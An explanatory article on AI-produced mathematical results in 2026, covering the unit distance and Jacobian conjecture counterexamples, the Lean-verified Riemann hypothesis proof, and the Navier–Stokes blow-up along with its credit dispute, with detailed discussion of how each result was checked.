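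This could fail because the grid may become too sparse as f grows, and because not every combination of factors corresponds to a number in the field. A theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence of fields in which both problems stay manageable and the chosen prime still splits completely. The construction then has at most Bᶠ points and at least Aᶠ unit distances, up to a factor of 2, where A and B are constants and A is larger than B. So the number of unit distances grows at least as fast as n^(log A/log B), an exponent greater than 1.

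Most of these ingredients already existed. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) trace the method of choosing factors to Ellenberg and Venkatesh, and the fields with splitting primes to Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. They consider letting the degree grow without limit to be one of the new ingredients. Their version of the proof uses the single prime 101 and gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. The model's version used several primes, which they considered unnecessarily subtle.

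None of the papers gives a specific set of points with more unit distances than the grid, and small examples have fewer. Understanding AI drew a simple example with 1,345 points and 5,916 unit distances, whereas a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

### Checking, computing and the human part

Lijie Chen ran the model at OpenAI, and Chen's colleagues Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked its proof. Nine outside mathematicians, including Alon, Bloom, Sawin and the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, then verified the argument and published the simplified version. Litt, whom OpenAI had asked because he knew the number theory, wrote that it didn't take him long to be convinced.

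A complete Lean proof took another month, as Kevin Buzzard describes in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a July post on the Xena Project blog. Within a week of the announcement, the company Logical Intelligence had formalized the argument, but it assumed that the deep theorem about number fields was true. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a complete formalization of 1.2 million lines, which OpenAI's Sol model had written in three weeks under his guidance.

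According to Alon and colleagues, the model produced the mathematics "in one shot", and people then used OpenAI's Codex to improve the exposition. OpenAI says it was testing a general-purpose reasoning model, not one built for mathematics, on a collection of Erdős problems. People therefore seem to have given almost no mathematical help, apart from choosing the collection.

OpenAI was less open about the effort. Sawin told Gizmodo, in *An OpenAI Model ‘Disproved’ a Famous Math Conjecture*, that outsiders don't know how much computing power the company used, how many problems it tried, or how it set the system up, so they can't fully judge how hard the problem was for the model. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the result doesn't show all the times AI has produced an incorrect proof.

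OpenAI reran the model on this problem with different amounts of computing. Understanding AI reports that the model succeeded about half the time when given the most computing, so the disproof was not a rare fluke. But OpenAI measured this only after the model had solved the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often the model would succeed on the rest of the collection. Soon afterwards, Xiao Ma, a postdoc at the University of Michigan, got GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, to disprove the conjecture with a small hint.

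Gowers said that if a person had written the paper and submitted it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's most selective journals, and the editors had asked him for a quick opinion, he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation". He thought that no earlier AI-generated proof came close. Sawin was less impressed. He could see why the idea was hard to come up with, but said that people come up with such ideas all the time. Wood believes that a group with the nine's expertise would have found a counterexample if it had spent as much time looking for one as the nine spent reading the model's. She adds that nobody had any particular reason to assemble such a group.

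People and AI systems have since improved the bound together. To reach 1.014, Sawin had to change almost every step of the model's argument. Emmerich (2026), in *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates*, improved Sawin's exponent by using a computer to optimise the choice of primes. By late May, a public record of the bounds, *Erdős unit distance exponent*, listed a value of 1.0358, marked as unverified, from a mathematician working with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. The true exponent is still unknown, and Sawin showed that this type of construction can't go beyond about 1.243, which is below the upper limit of 4/3.

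Researchers have also applied the high-degree fields to other questions. *The sharp exponent for the minimal distance problem* (2026) began with its human author's plan to use them but credits the decisive new idea entirely to GPT-5.6 Pro.

### The Jacobian conjecture and its counterexample

A polynomial map sends each point to a point whose coordinates are polynomials in the original coordinates. For example, G(x, y) = (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). The polynomial map (x, y) ↦ (x − y², y) undoes G.

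The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much the map magnifies a tiny region around each point. It is the determinant of the square table containing the derivative of each output with respect to each input. For G, the rows of the table are (1, 2y) and (0, 1), so the determinant is 1 × 1 − 2y × 0 = 1. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends neighbouring points to different places. The map H(x, y) = (x², y) has determinant 2x, which is zero when x = 0, and H sends both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (1, 0).

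In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller conjectured that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map is the same non-zero number everywhere, then some polynomial map undoes it. No two points would then have the same image. The coordinates can be complex, and there can be any number of them.

There was some evidence both for and against the conjecture. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (2026) reports that Wang proved it for polynomials of degree at most 2 in any number of variables, and that Moh confirmed it in two variables up to degree 100. But Pinchuk had found a map of the real plane that sends different points to the same place, even though its Jacobian determinant, while not constant, is never zero.

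On 19 July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample in three variables. It has the following outputs, as *On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) gives them:

```
f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z
```

The determinant is −2 everywhere. Multiplying out nine derivatives is tedious, but a substitution shortens the check. Let u = 1 + xy and s = 5 − 3u − x²z. Then, wherever x isn't zero,

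```
f₁ = (u + u² − su³)/x²
f₂ = (2 + 4u − 3su²)/x
f₃ = xs
```

The determinant of these three expressions with respect to x, u and s is 2/x³, since every other term cancels. The change from x, y and z to x, u and s has determinant −x³. By the chain rule, the determinant with respect to x, y and z is the product of these two, which is −2 wherever x isn't zero. Since this determinant is a polynomial, it must also equal −2 where x is zero.

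It remains to find two points with the same image. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy = −3/2 and so 1 + xy = −1/2. Then:

- f₁ = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- f₂ = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

At (−1, 3/2, 13/2), xy is again −3/2, so f₁ doesn't change, while f₂ and f₃ only change sign and so remain 0. Both points therefore go to (−1/4, 0, 0), as does a third point, (0, 0, −1/4). An inverse would have to send (−1/4, 0, 0) back to all three points, which no map can do, so the conjecture is false.

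The conjecture is also false for any larger number of variables, because the counterexample can be extended by leaving the extra coordinates unchanged. The two-variable case was still open in August, and this counterexample doesn't affect it.

Buzzard told Fortune's Eva Roytburg that someone had already verified the map in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*). Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in Isabelle, another proof-checking system.

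The human contribution is much less clear than in the unit distance case. Ramos and colleagues report that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. The other clue is in Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), which describes how a staff member without mathematical training kept Claude working on a different problem with messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself". In a footnote, Anthropic adds that a similarly encouraging prompt helped Claude disprove the Jacobian conjecture, but doesn't say whether that prompt also contained mathematics, which matters because Alpöge is an accomplished number theorist.

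### How much of this was search?

When Gowers first heard about the unit distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening wondering whether "it would be all over for mathematicians very soon", and was relieved the next morning to learn that it was a disproof. He could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, without any deep insight, though he added that he wasn't saying this had happened.

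The model can't have refuted the unit distance conjecture by the crudest kind of search, in which a computer generates candidates and tests them one by one. The conjecture concerns how fast the maximum number of unit distances grows with the number of points, so no finite set of points refutes it. The model had to find an infinite family of point sets and prove a result that holds for the whole family.

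Trial and error with number fields would also have been discouraging. Sawin explains that the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one number field and take larger and larger pieces of its grid. This gives the same bound as Erdős's whichever field one picks, so it gives no hint that changing the field could help. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto, another of the nine, had tried to build a counterexample by varying the field while keeping its degree limited. He considered letting the degree grow but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out, and he made no progress.

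The model did search through ideas, though. Arul Shankar, also one of the nine, read its chain of thought, the working that a model writes before it answers. The model quickly tried a vast range of ideas from across mathematics, mostly to find a counterexample. One passage raised the possibility that the enormous degree of some constructions was "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Once the model reached the crucial idea, it worked out the proof methodically. Shankar concluded that current models can have original, ingenious ideas. Bloom instead emphasised the model's patience and wide knowledge. To solve the problem, a person would have had to spend serious time on it, doubt Erdős, see promise in other number fields and know the relevant theory, and hardly anyone met all four conditions.

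To make "insight" measurable, Gowers suggests defining a proof's difficulty as, roughly, the length of the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For the unit distance disproof, the first two hints might be to look for a counterexample and to generalise Erdős's grid. Sawin supplied a third, to use fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes small, and thought that even this would probably leave some real work. Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short, and expects a much longer one for a related theorem of Guth and Katz on how few different distances n points can determine. He admits that he is speculating and doesn't know the number theory well, but his measure fits the finding that GPT-5.5 needed only a small hint.

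The Jacobian counterexample is a more natural target for search, because a computer can test any candidate immediately. But brute force was unlikely to find it, as Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. The map has degree 7, so its Jacobian determinant could have degree as high as 18, and making all the non-constant terms vanish would mean satisfying about 1,300 equations. A general polynomial of degree 7 in three variables has 120 coefficients, so the map's three polynomials have only 360 to adjust, far too few for a solution to be likely by chance.

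This argument rules out a blind search, but not one that starts from the right structure. The counterexample has a symmetry: replacing x, y and z with x/t, ty and t²z multiplies the three outputs by t², t and 1/t. A map with this symmetry and outputs of degree at most 7, 6 and 5 has only 21 coefficients to choose, and they must satisfy 26 equations. That is a small problem for a computer, and the hard part is knowing to search among these maps.

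Mathematicians have since found reasons to look there. Tao's post presents the counterexample as a disguised form of polynomial multiplication. A cubic with three different roots can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic in three ways. For example, (z − 1)(z − 2)(z − 3) equals (z − 1)(z² − 5z + 6), (z − 2)(z² − 4z + 3) and (z − 3)(z² − 3z + 2). The map that multiplies the factors therefore sends three different starting points to the same product. If the root of the linear factor isn't also a root of the quadratic, a small change to the cubic can't turn one factorisation into another, so the map never merges neighbouring points. The problem must then be cut down to three dimensions so that the starting points form ordinary three-dimensional space. One particular cut achieves this, but Tao says he has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation of why.

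*An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) takes a different route, based on the fact that if a polynomial map has a polynomial inverse, none of its components can be a product of two non-constant polynomials. To find a counterexample, it is therefore enough to find a polynomial that factors this way and extend it to a map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant. In Alpöge's map, the component f₃ factors as x(2 − 3xy − x²z).

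Both explanations came after the answer, so they don't show how Claude found it. On a forum, SonOfLilit, who isn't a mathematician, pointed out that nobody had published the chain of thought and tried to reconstruct one (SonOfLilit, in *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*). A copy of Fable that had seen the answer wrote hints, such as looking in three dimensions and for a map that sends three points to one. With these hints, a fresh copy found the counterexample again. This shows that Fable could complete the search once it had the structure, but doesn't establish that it found the structure unaided.

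So the evidence for insight is better in the unit distance case, where mathematicians could read the model's working and people seem to have contributed no mathematics. The objection that "it only needed search" holds in both cases only if the search starts with a good idea of where to look, and human mathematicians search that way too. The objection is a stronger reason for caution about what models will do next because, as Bloom points out, a proof of the unit distance conjecture would probably have required powerful new geometric tools, and the disproof introduced none.

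A counterexample is also easy to underrate once someone has found it. A week before the Jacobian announcement, Mathew sent Buzzard another counterexample, this one found by OpenAI's Sol, to a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck in algebraic geometry. The Lean file was only 1,076 lines long. One of Buzzard's colleagues at Imperial College said that such an easy answer just showed that people hadn't spent enough time on the problem, but Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on it.

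## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematicians could check both counterexamples by reading them, but nobody had read the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis when Levent Alpöge released it on 20 November 2026. Alpöge admitted that he hadn't mastered large parts of it. Within a week, computer checks had nevertheless established that the proof is correct.

### What the hypothesis says about primes

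Among the first 100 whole numbers, 25 are prime, but among the first million only 78,498 are. Near a large number x, about one number in log x is prime, where log is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to x. For a million, the estimate is about 78,627, which is 129 too high.

The Riemann hypothesis implies that this error is less than √x × log x / 8π for every x above 2,657. When x is a million, that limit is about 550. Since √x has about half as many digits as x, the estimate gets roughly the first half of the digits right.

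Riemann studied the error through the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

This sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians can extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, the "trivial" zeros, and at infinitely many other points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. Each of these other zeros adds a fluctuation to the prime count that grows like x raised to the zero's real part. They come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, such as 0.7 and 0.3, so the fluctuations are smallest if every one of these zeros has a real part of exactly 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis is that they all do, which would put them on a single line, called the critical line. A 2026 paper that lists Anthropic's Claude as its author recounts that Riemann thought this very likely in 1859 but didn't pursue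 a proof because he didn't need one for his immediate purpose.

### The release and the first checks

Anthropic reported in August that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had found the related result in that paper along the way. In October OpenAI released an AI-generated proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker statement that the zeros' real parts stay at least some fixed distance from 1. Human experts had already worked through the proof when Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). According to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026), Tao called the proof the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

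Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis the next month. He posted a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* counts 175,187 files and 17,374,215 lines in the archive.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo that claimed a proof of the generalised hypothesis, developed without AI. Within hours, readers using several AI models had reported problems in it, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The first reports on Alpöge's archive came just as quickly and were favourable. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) recorded that all the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC that day. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities'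 *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct. The Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed this statement.

Kevin Buzzard was more cautious. Maier reports that he was waiting for Comparator to finish its full run. It had already matched the statements, but Lean's own kernel, which can use only one processor thread, needed many hours to recheck a proof of this size.

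### What the checkers compared

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) had appeared nine days earlier, and the communities organised their statement around its four questions: whether the Lean statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

Stating a conjecture correctly in Lean can take a lot of work. A draft Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem, relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. For the Riemann hypothesis, Mathlib already had a short statement: if s is a complex number with ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a trivial zero nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The condition about 1 is there because ζ has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one of about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* recounts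 that the statement originally lacked this condition, until Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. If the assigned value had been 0, the statement without the condition would have been false for a reason unrelated to primes. The condition makes no difference because the value isn't 0, but the episode shows how closely number theorists had read the statement.

Volunteers wrote a file that contains only the statement and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a second program, con-leche, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches this statement. Sutherland also found that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that the 8,322 Mathlib files in the build were identical to the official ones, which rules out an altered definition.

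Lean's kernel replayed every file to test the proof itself. Sutherland also exported the complete proof as 62 gigabytes of plain data, which can't run any code, and gave it to independently written kernels. Nanoda accepted it in 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo used Claude Code to run their checks, so Claude helped check its own proof. This matters little, because dozens of other people rebuilt the archive and got the same export.

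Con-leche also addresses the deeper worry that Lean's logic itself might be flawed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he developed it after AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Breitner adds that he has never seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

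The joint statement listed Lean's official kernel among the programs that had accepted the exported proof, but Maier reports that the kernel's run and Comparator's were both still unfinished on the morning of 22 November. By then, Comparator had completed a full run on Robin's inequality, a consequence of the proof. Under this inequality, the divisors of any whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ × n × log log n, where γ is about 0.577. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Because its statement doesn't mention the zeta function, this run also protects against a mistake in Mathlib's definition of that function.

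Buzzard's check has since succeeded on a much shorter proof of the same theorems, which Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted on 25 November. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Comparator accepted it the next day, after a five-hour run with six kernels. The shorter proof uses a different version of Mathlib, and Sutherland has not formally checked that every underlying definition is equivalent. But its statement of the hypothesis reads the same, and a correct proof on either version is enough. The hypothesis could now be false only if all these kernels had missed an error or set theory were inconsistent, and neither is a serious reason for doubt.

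### The generalised hypothesis

The archive proves five theorems. Two are versions of the classical hypothesis, and the other three extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, which resemble the zeta function but have a repeating pattern of numerators. With the pattern 1, 0, −1, 0, for example, the function is

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

Its zeros control how evenly the primes split between those that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5 and 13, and those that leave remainder 3, such as 7 and 11. The generalised hypothesis is that if a zero of such a function has real part strictly between 0 and 1, that real part is 1/2.

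The Lean and Mathlib communities certified only the classical hypothesis. Sutherland's and Rubinstein's checks cover all five theorems, so the computer evidence for the generalised version is as good as for the classical one. But the generalised version's statements come from the archive, not from Mathlib, so fewer people have read them. Artificial Wasteland went through them clause by clause and used Lean to prove what some of the conditions exclude. For example, some Dirichlet L-functions have zeros with real part exactly 0, so the theorem would be false without the word "strictly".

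Mathematicians often use "generalised Riemann hypothesis" to mean a broader claim. The archive doesn't cover Dedekind zeta functions or automorphic L-functions, two larger families, although Alpöge expects the method to extend further.

### The idea behind the proof

Alpöge says the argument descends from Stepanov's method, which proves a simpler analogue of the hypothesis. For an equation such as y² = x³ + 1, this analogue implies that the number of solutions modulo a prime p differs from p by at most 2√p. Working modulo p means treating two numbers as equal if they differ by a multiple of p.

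Stepanov constructed a polynomial that is zero many times at every solution, just as (x − 2)³ is zero three times at x = 2. A non-zero polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counted with these repetitions. If it is zero m times at each of N solutions, then mN ≤ D, so N ≤ D/m. The method works because D can grow a little more slowly than m, so a large m gives a sharp bound.

This doesn't carry over easily to whole numbers. A polynomial vanishes more than once at a point if its derivative also vanishes there, but whole numbers have no obvious derivative. The new proof replaces repeated vanishing with a chain of theta lifts, one for each repetition. A theta lift turns one automorphic form, a highly symmetric function, into another with a different group of symmetries. For a sum over primes up to X, the chain has about √X lifts, or about 1,000 when X is a million.

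An online atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), traces how this leads to the hypothesis. The theta lifts and other tools from number theory give an upper bound of x^(1/2 + 9ε) on the difference between a weighted sum over primes and their powers and its expected value, where ε can be as small as one likes. The bound holds for every x in certain ranges from Y to Y^(3/2), and there are such ranges with Y as large as one likes. A zero to the right of the critical line would push the difference above this bound somewhere in those ranges, so there can't be one. There can't be one to the left either, because zeros off the line come in pairs, one on each side.

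The difficulty is in proving the upper bound. The last two steps are well understood, and the atlas checks them separately in Lean by assuming that bound.

### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

The only detailed account of the collaboration is Alpöge's own, which *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length. The account includes a timeline, compiled by Claude, that runs from an argument from OpenAI on 6 October to the generalised hypothesis on 16 November. Alpöge recognised OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the repeated zeros. He had been planning to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the project to a comparable setting for the real problem.

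After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His main example is the length of the chain, which Claude suggested should be about √X lifts. He also says he has little mastery of automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which the final argument relies on. So Alpöge found the starting point and chose the direction, while Claude supplied at least one decisive idea and much of the technique.

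This is a participant's recollection, and the Lean checks can't confirm it. Alpöge also works for Anthropic, which makes Claude, and he released the proof the day after the company's stock-market debut, although he rejects the cynical explanation for the timing. A full record of the conversations would show how often he corrected Claude and how specific his suggestions were. It is also unclear whether Claude could have found the proof with a less expert partner. Its failure in the summer doesn't settle this, because OpenAI's argument wasn't available then.

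The cost of the proof is also unknown. Alpöge's account covers ideas and dates but not the amount of computing or the number of approaches that failed, so readers can't use it to estimate what another proof of this difficulty would cost or how likely an attempt would be to succeed.

Selective reporting is less of a worry here than with most announced results, because people had named the Riemann hypothesis as a test for AI for decades. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, and adds that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035. The result is therefore good evidence of what AI can now do with an expert's help, though it doesn't establish a success rate.

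### The explanation, journals and the prize

Alpöge had Claude turn the proof into prose, but the result ran to more than 250,000 pages and he decided not to publish it. He says its first theorem began with an explanation that a real number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. Thomas Bloom told reporters that the length surprised him more than the claim.

Much of that length was unnecessary. Sernau's compact version has about 76,000 lines of Lean, less than 0.5% of the original, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. These shorter versions make the proof far easier to study, though they are still computer code.

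Rubinstein has been writing a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. The second draft, dated 22 November, has 265 pages and covers only the zeta function. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that bound to thirteen further statements, none of which it proves outright. Other experts have started to explain the proof in person. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne talk about it, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports.

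Conventional journal review requires a paper, which Alpöge has not yet written. On 25 November, Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) listed a definitive exposition and recognition by the Clay Mathematics Institute as the two things still missing. The institute offers $1 million for a solution and still listed the problem as active on 24 November, according to MoveTheNeedle.news. Its rules require a qualifying publication, a wait of at least two years after it appears, and general acceptance by mathematicians. A qualifying paper published in December 2026 could therefore not win the prize before December 2028.

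## Other famous problems solved between September and November 2026

The Riemann hypothesis was the third Clay prize problem in eleven weeks on which AI systems produced a major result. On 8 September OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, and on 26 October it announced a proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem. That autumn AI systems also proved a conjecture about how waves focus, found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication and proved a conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Because these five other results all have Lean proofs of their central theorems, most of the arguments about them concern whether the formal theorem was the right one, whose ideas the proof used and how much people steered the work.

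### Navier–Stokes: a fluid that blows up

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid:

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f  and  ∇·u = 0

Here u is the velocity at each point and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as gravity or the push of a propeller. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The term (u·∇)u describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can concentrate fast motion into a smaller space. Viscosity counteracts this by smoothing the flow.

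A much simpler equation shows what it means for a solution to blow up. Suppose a quantity x starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its own square. Then x = 1/(1 − t), so x is 2 at time 0.5 and 10 at time 0.9, and it has no finite value at time 1. Mathematicians wanted to know whether an initially smooth fluid flow can blow up like this despite its viscosity. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that the fluid equations always have solutions in a generalised sense, but he couldn't show that they stay smooth.

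The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements in its official problem description, written by Charles Fefferman of Princeton. In statements A and B, there is no outside force, and a smooth start always leads to a smooth flow for all time. A concerns a fluid that fills infinite space, and B concerns one whose motion repeats from one box of space to the next. In statements C and D, smoothness can fail in those two settings, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

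According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company's agents proved statements C and D of the problem. They constructed a flow that starts at rest, is driven by a smooth force and always has finite energy, but whose speed grows without limit within a finite time. The flow is a vortex that spirals inwards and stretches out as it shrinks. Smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations are unique, so no other solution with the same start and force can remain smooth.

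The outside force makes the problem easier, because anyone can write down an incompressible flow that blows up, substitute it into the first equation and define f as whatever makes the two sides equal. But f will normally blow up too, and C and D require it to stay smooth. The terms for acceleration, momentum, pressure and viscosity therefore have to become enormous while cancelling so precisely that what remains is smooth. OpenAI describes this cancellation as the main technical challenge.

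So the result qualifies under the official wording, but many specialists cared more about the version without a force. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, calls the forced version less interesting and says people expect it to be much easier. On 20 November, the day Levent Alpöge released the Riemann proof, he and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also posted a heavily AI-assisted proof that a fluid can blow up with no outside force. A force of zero is a smooth force, so this result would settle the official problem by itself. The proof comes with about 600,000 lines of Lean, but it also has a numerical part, which Liu says the two had not yet released.

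The practical consequences are small in either case, even though Scientific American described the equations as "fatally flawed". The equations treat a fluid as infinitely divisible, whereas real fluids consist of molecules. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that the blow-up has no immediate practical effect. It matters because it shows that even an idealised version of Newton's law allows such extreme behaviour.

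### A rumour and 10,000 agents

OpenAI said it had been training a new internal model since 28 August when, on 1 September, its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium Prize problems. By its account, they then set the model to work on all the open Millennium Prize problems, a few other important problems and some easier ones. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups of agents to prove statement A or B and others to prove C or D.

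After about 50 hours, a team of nearly 100 agents solved one of the easier problems by proving that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can blow up with no outside force. OpenAI's researchers concluded that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution and switched them to a newer version of the model. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the best insights from each group and pass them to the others. The successful group, with roughly 10,000 agents running at once, finished 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and check the Lean proof.

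People therefore chose the problem, noticed which line of work was succeeding and moved resources to it. OpenAI says its follow-up prompts drew on the agents' own intermediate results. If so, its staff contributed strategy but little or no mathematics.

The announcement also gives more information about failures than most do. OpenAI tried all six Millennium problems that were open at the time and reported a solution to one, Navier–Stokes. One in six isn't a fair success rate, because the agents on the other five lost much of their computing time when Navier–Stokes began to look promising. The agents generated about 130 billion tokens of output on Navier–Stokes, more than 20 times as many as for Claude's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and about 300 billion on all the problems together. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars. That is more than 10,000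 times the $200 per problem OpenAI had quoted for its ten results in August, although the August figure excluded failed attempts.

### The fight over credit

The agents built on a method that Luis Martínez-Zoroa introduced in his 2021 dissertation for constructing blow-ups with pen and paper, when most specialists were relying on computer simulations. By 2023 he and his adviser, Diego Córdoba, had shown that a version of the Euler equations blows up under a force that isn't smooth. They build the flow in infinitely many layers. Tao (2026) explained on Mathstodon that each layer adds a small, rapidly varying correction to the flow so far. The slower parts of the flow amplify the correction exponentially until it dominates, while it barely affects them. Each layer needs only a smooth force, but the sum of all the forces can be rough, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa hadn't been able to keep it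 smooth.

Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's agents relied heavily on this work, as did Buckmaster and Alpöge. The two had spent most of a year using several companies' models to develop the method, and by 22 August they had a Lean proof that the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. They intended to spend more time on the explanation but heard that OpenAI had learned of their progress. They released their results late on 7 September, about twelve hours before OpenAI's announcement, and Buckmaster apologised that one of the papers was "AI slop". Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

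Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their unpublished drafts into OpenAI's Codex, and Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's model had chosen the forced route, since he knew of almost nobody else working on it. The choice may have an innocent explanation, because OpenAI says its prompts gave some of the agents C and D as targets. OpenAI also says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that the proofs differ significantly. It acknowledges the pair's priority on the forced Euler equations. It says it is "unlikely" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but that it can't rule this out.

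That admission leaves a small but real doubt about contamination. It also matters to people outside fluid dynamics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the central issue is whether researchers can safely use these companies' tools on unpublished discoveries.

Buckmaster alleges that Bubeck twice proposed in private conversations that they leave Alpöge off a possible paper because he worked at Anthropic, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026). Bubeck gives a different account of the conversations. On 11 September, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Tao, Manjul Bhargava and Maryna Viazovska, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage mathematics.

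Lance Fortnow remarked in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that Lean had become a time-stamp, a way to claim a theorem before writing it up in a form that people can follow. A reader of the post argued that the rumour mattered more than OpenAI's account suggests, because human mathematicians had already found a promising path and the hardest part of research is knowing which problems are within reach of current methods. This is a good argument against treating the proof as evidence that the agents could have solved any equally famous problem, though many people had known about the same path for several years without completing a proof.

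OpenAI's Lean proof is about 230,000 lines long. The written proof had not completed independent review when The Pioneer reported on it in mid-September. Liu notes a later dispute about whether the formal statement matches the informal one, and cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen whose title begins *Navier–Stokes lost in translation*. Such a dispute is more plausible here than for Fermat's Last Theorem, because a formal version of C has to express smoothness, the rate at which the force fades at large distances, and finite energy, and a mistake in any of these could change the problem.

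### Yang–Mills: a theory that physicists already used

Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical basis of the Standard Model of particle physics, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. DoNews' *杨振宁当年的遗憾，被OpenAI补上了?* (2026) explains the symmetry behind it with clocks. If every clock moves forward by an hour, the time difference between Beijing and Tokyo stays the same. If each city resets its clock as it likes, a traveller needs a conversion rule for each leg. In physics, a field supplies the conversion rules, and a force is present when the conversions around a closed loop don't cancel. In Yang–Mills theory, the order of the conversions also matters, so the field acts on itself, which makes the theory far harder than electromagnetism.

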